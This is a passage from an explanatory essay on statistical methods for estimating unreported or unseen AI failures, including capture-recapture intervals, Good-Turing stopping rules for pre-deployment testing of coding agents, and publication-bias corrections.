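The intervals at the bottom of the table contained the true number again because they were nearly fifty times as wide as those at the top, which made them useless. When losses were a fifth higher, the intervals were barely wider than normal, so an analyst would have had no warning that four in five were wrong. These losses were simulated, and Theodoro added the analysis after the planned experiments. In a repeat with different random deletions, 25% of the intervals contained the true number, instead of 19%.

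The method did much better in a live test, in which Theodoro repeatedly shut down the software that delivered two of the records. The intervals contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, mostly around times when the laptop slept or ran on battery power. If those runs count as failures, the success rate falls from 97% to 90%. Without the before-and-after comparison, the intervals contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the two remaining records had lost many of the same actions in the same outages.

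A second list therefore helps most if it misses cases for different reasons from the first. Another database built from news stories would add little to an estimate of chatbot dependence. A survey of users or records from clinics might add a lot, if researchers could match cases across the lists. Theodoro found that matching has to be nearly exact. When records were matched by what an action did instead of by a unique code, only 40% of intervals contained the true value in one of the two settings.

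A related method estimates the chance that the next conversation will reveal a type of failure that testers have never seen. The classic version, named after Alan Turing and I. J. Good, divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of conversations. If 20 types each appeared once in 1,000 conversations, the chance is about 2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that lets a developer check the result after every test and stop when the upper limit on this chance is low enough.

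In one experiment, Li and colleagues sorted sessions with coding agents into 538 types of failure and calculated an upper limit on the share of future sessions that would involve a type testing had missed. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring this limit below 10%. At a limit of 10%, up to 100,000 of the next million sessions could still involve a missed type. Using automated labels reduced the number of sessions that needed a careful label to 896, but raised the total number of sessions to 8,943.

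This is useful for deciding when to stop testing. But the test sessions have to resemble real use, or differ from it in known ways, and someone has to recognise each failure. The limit also doesn't distinguish a trivial new failure from a catastrophic one.

### Modelling the filter

Analysts who can see only published results can try to model how those results were selected. Researchers who combine medical or psychological studies have done this for decades. The statistician Larry Hedges developed models in which a study's chance of publication depends on whether its result is statistically significant. In *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (2019), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy showed that this chance can be estimated by comparing original studies with systematic attempts to repeat them, or by comparing many studies of the same question that differ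 in precision.

For example, suppose journals publish every study in which an attack on an AI system succeeds more than 20% of the time, but only one in ten of the others. A reader who finds 50 studies above that rate and 5 below it can infer that researchers carried out about 50 of each.

The antidepressant trials provide a rough test of this kind of correction, because the FDA's files show the true share of positive trials. Suppose an analyst knew that a positive trial had a 97% chance of being published accurately and a negative one had an 8% chance. Dividing the journals' 48 positive and 3 negative trials by these chances gives about 49 and 36, so the corrected share of positive trials is 58%, compared with 94% in the journals and 51% in the FDA's files. The correction removes most of the bias but not all of it, because it doesn't account for the eleven unfavourable trials that journals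 presented as favourable.

This kind of correction does not work for a class of failure with no published findings, because zero divided by any pass rate is still zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the same problem with an automated judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in an AI agent's work. If such a judge flags 10% of cases and raises no false alarms, the true rate is about 50%. On one set of cases the judge flagged nothing, so no formula could recover the true rate.

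AI reporting also lacks most of the data that these models need. Independent repeats are rare. In Reuel and colleagues' collection, 98.2% of the combinations of AI model and test had results from only one party. Where several organisations had used the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. Selective reporting could explain this, but so could different settings, which most reports leave out. Developers also update or withdraw models, so a later tester may not be able to repeat the original test.

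The filters are also harder to model than those in medicine. Much of the selection in medicine depends on whether a result is statistically significant, which readers can usually work out from the article. An AI finding may be filtered out because it is familiar, hard to fix or useful to a competitor, and no published number measures these qualities. But some of the gaps would be easy to fill. If a bug bounty published how many reports it rejected and why, analysts would know the pass rate at triage without modelling it.
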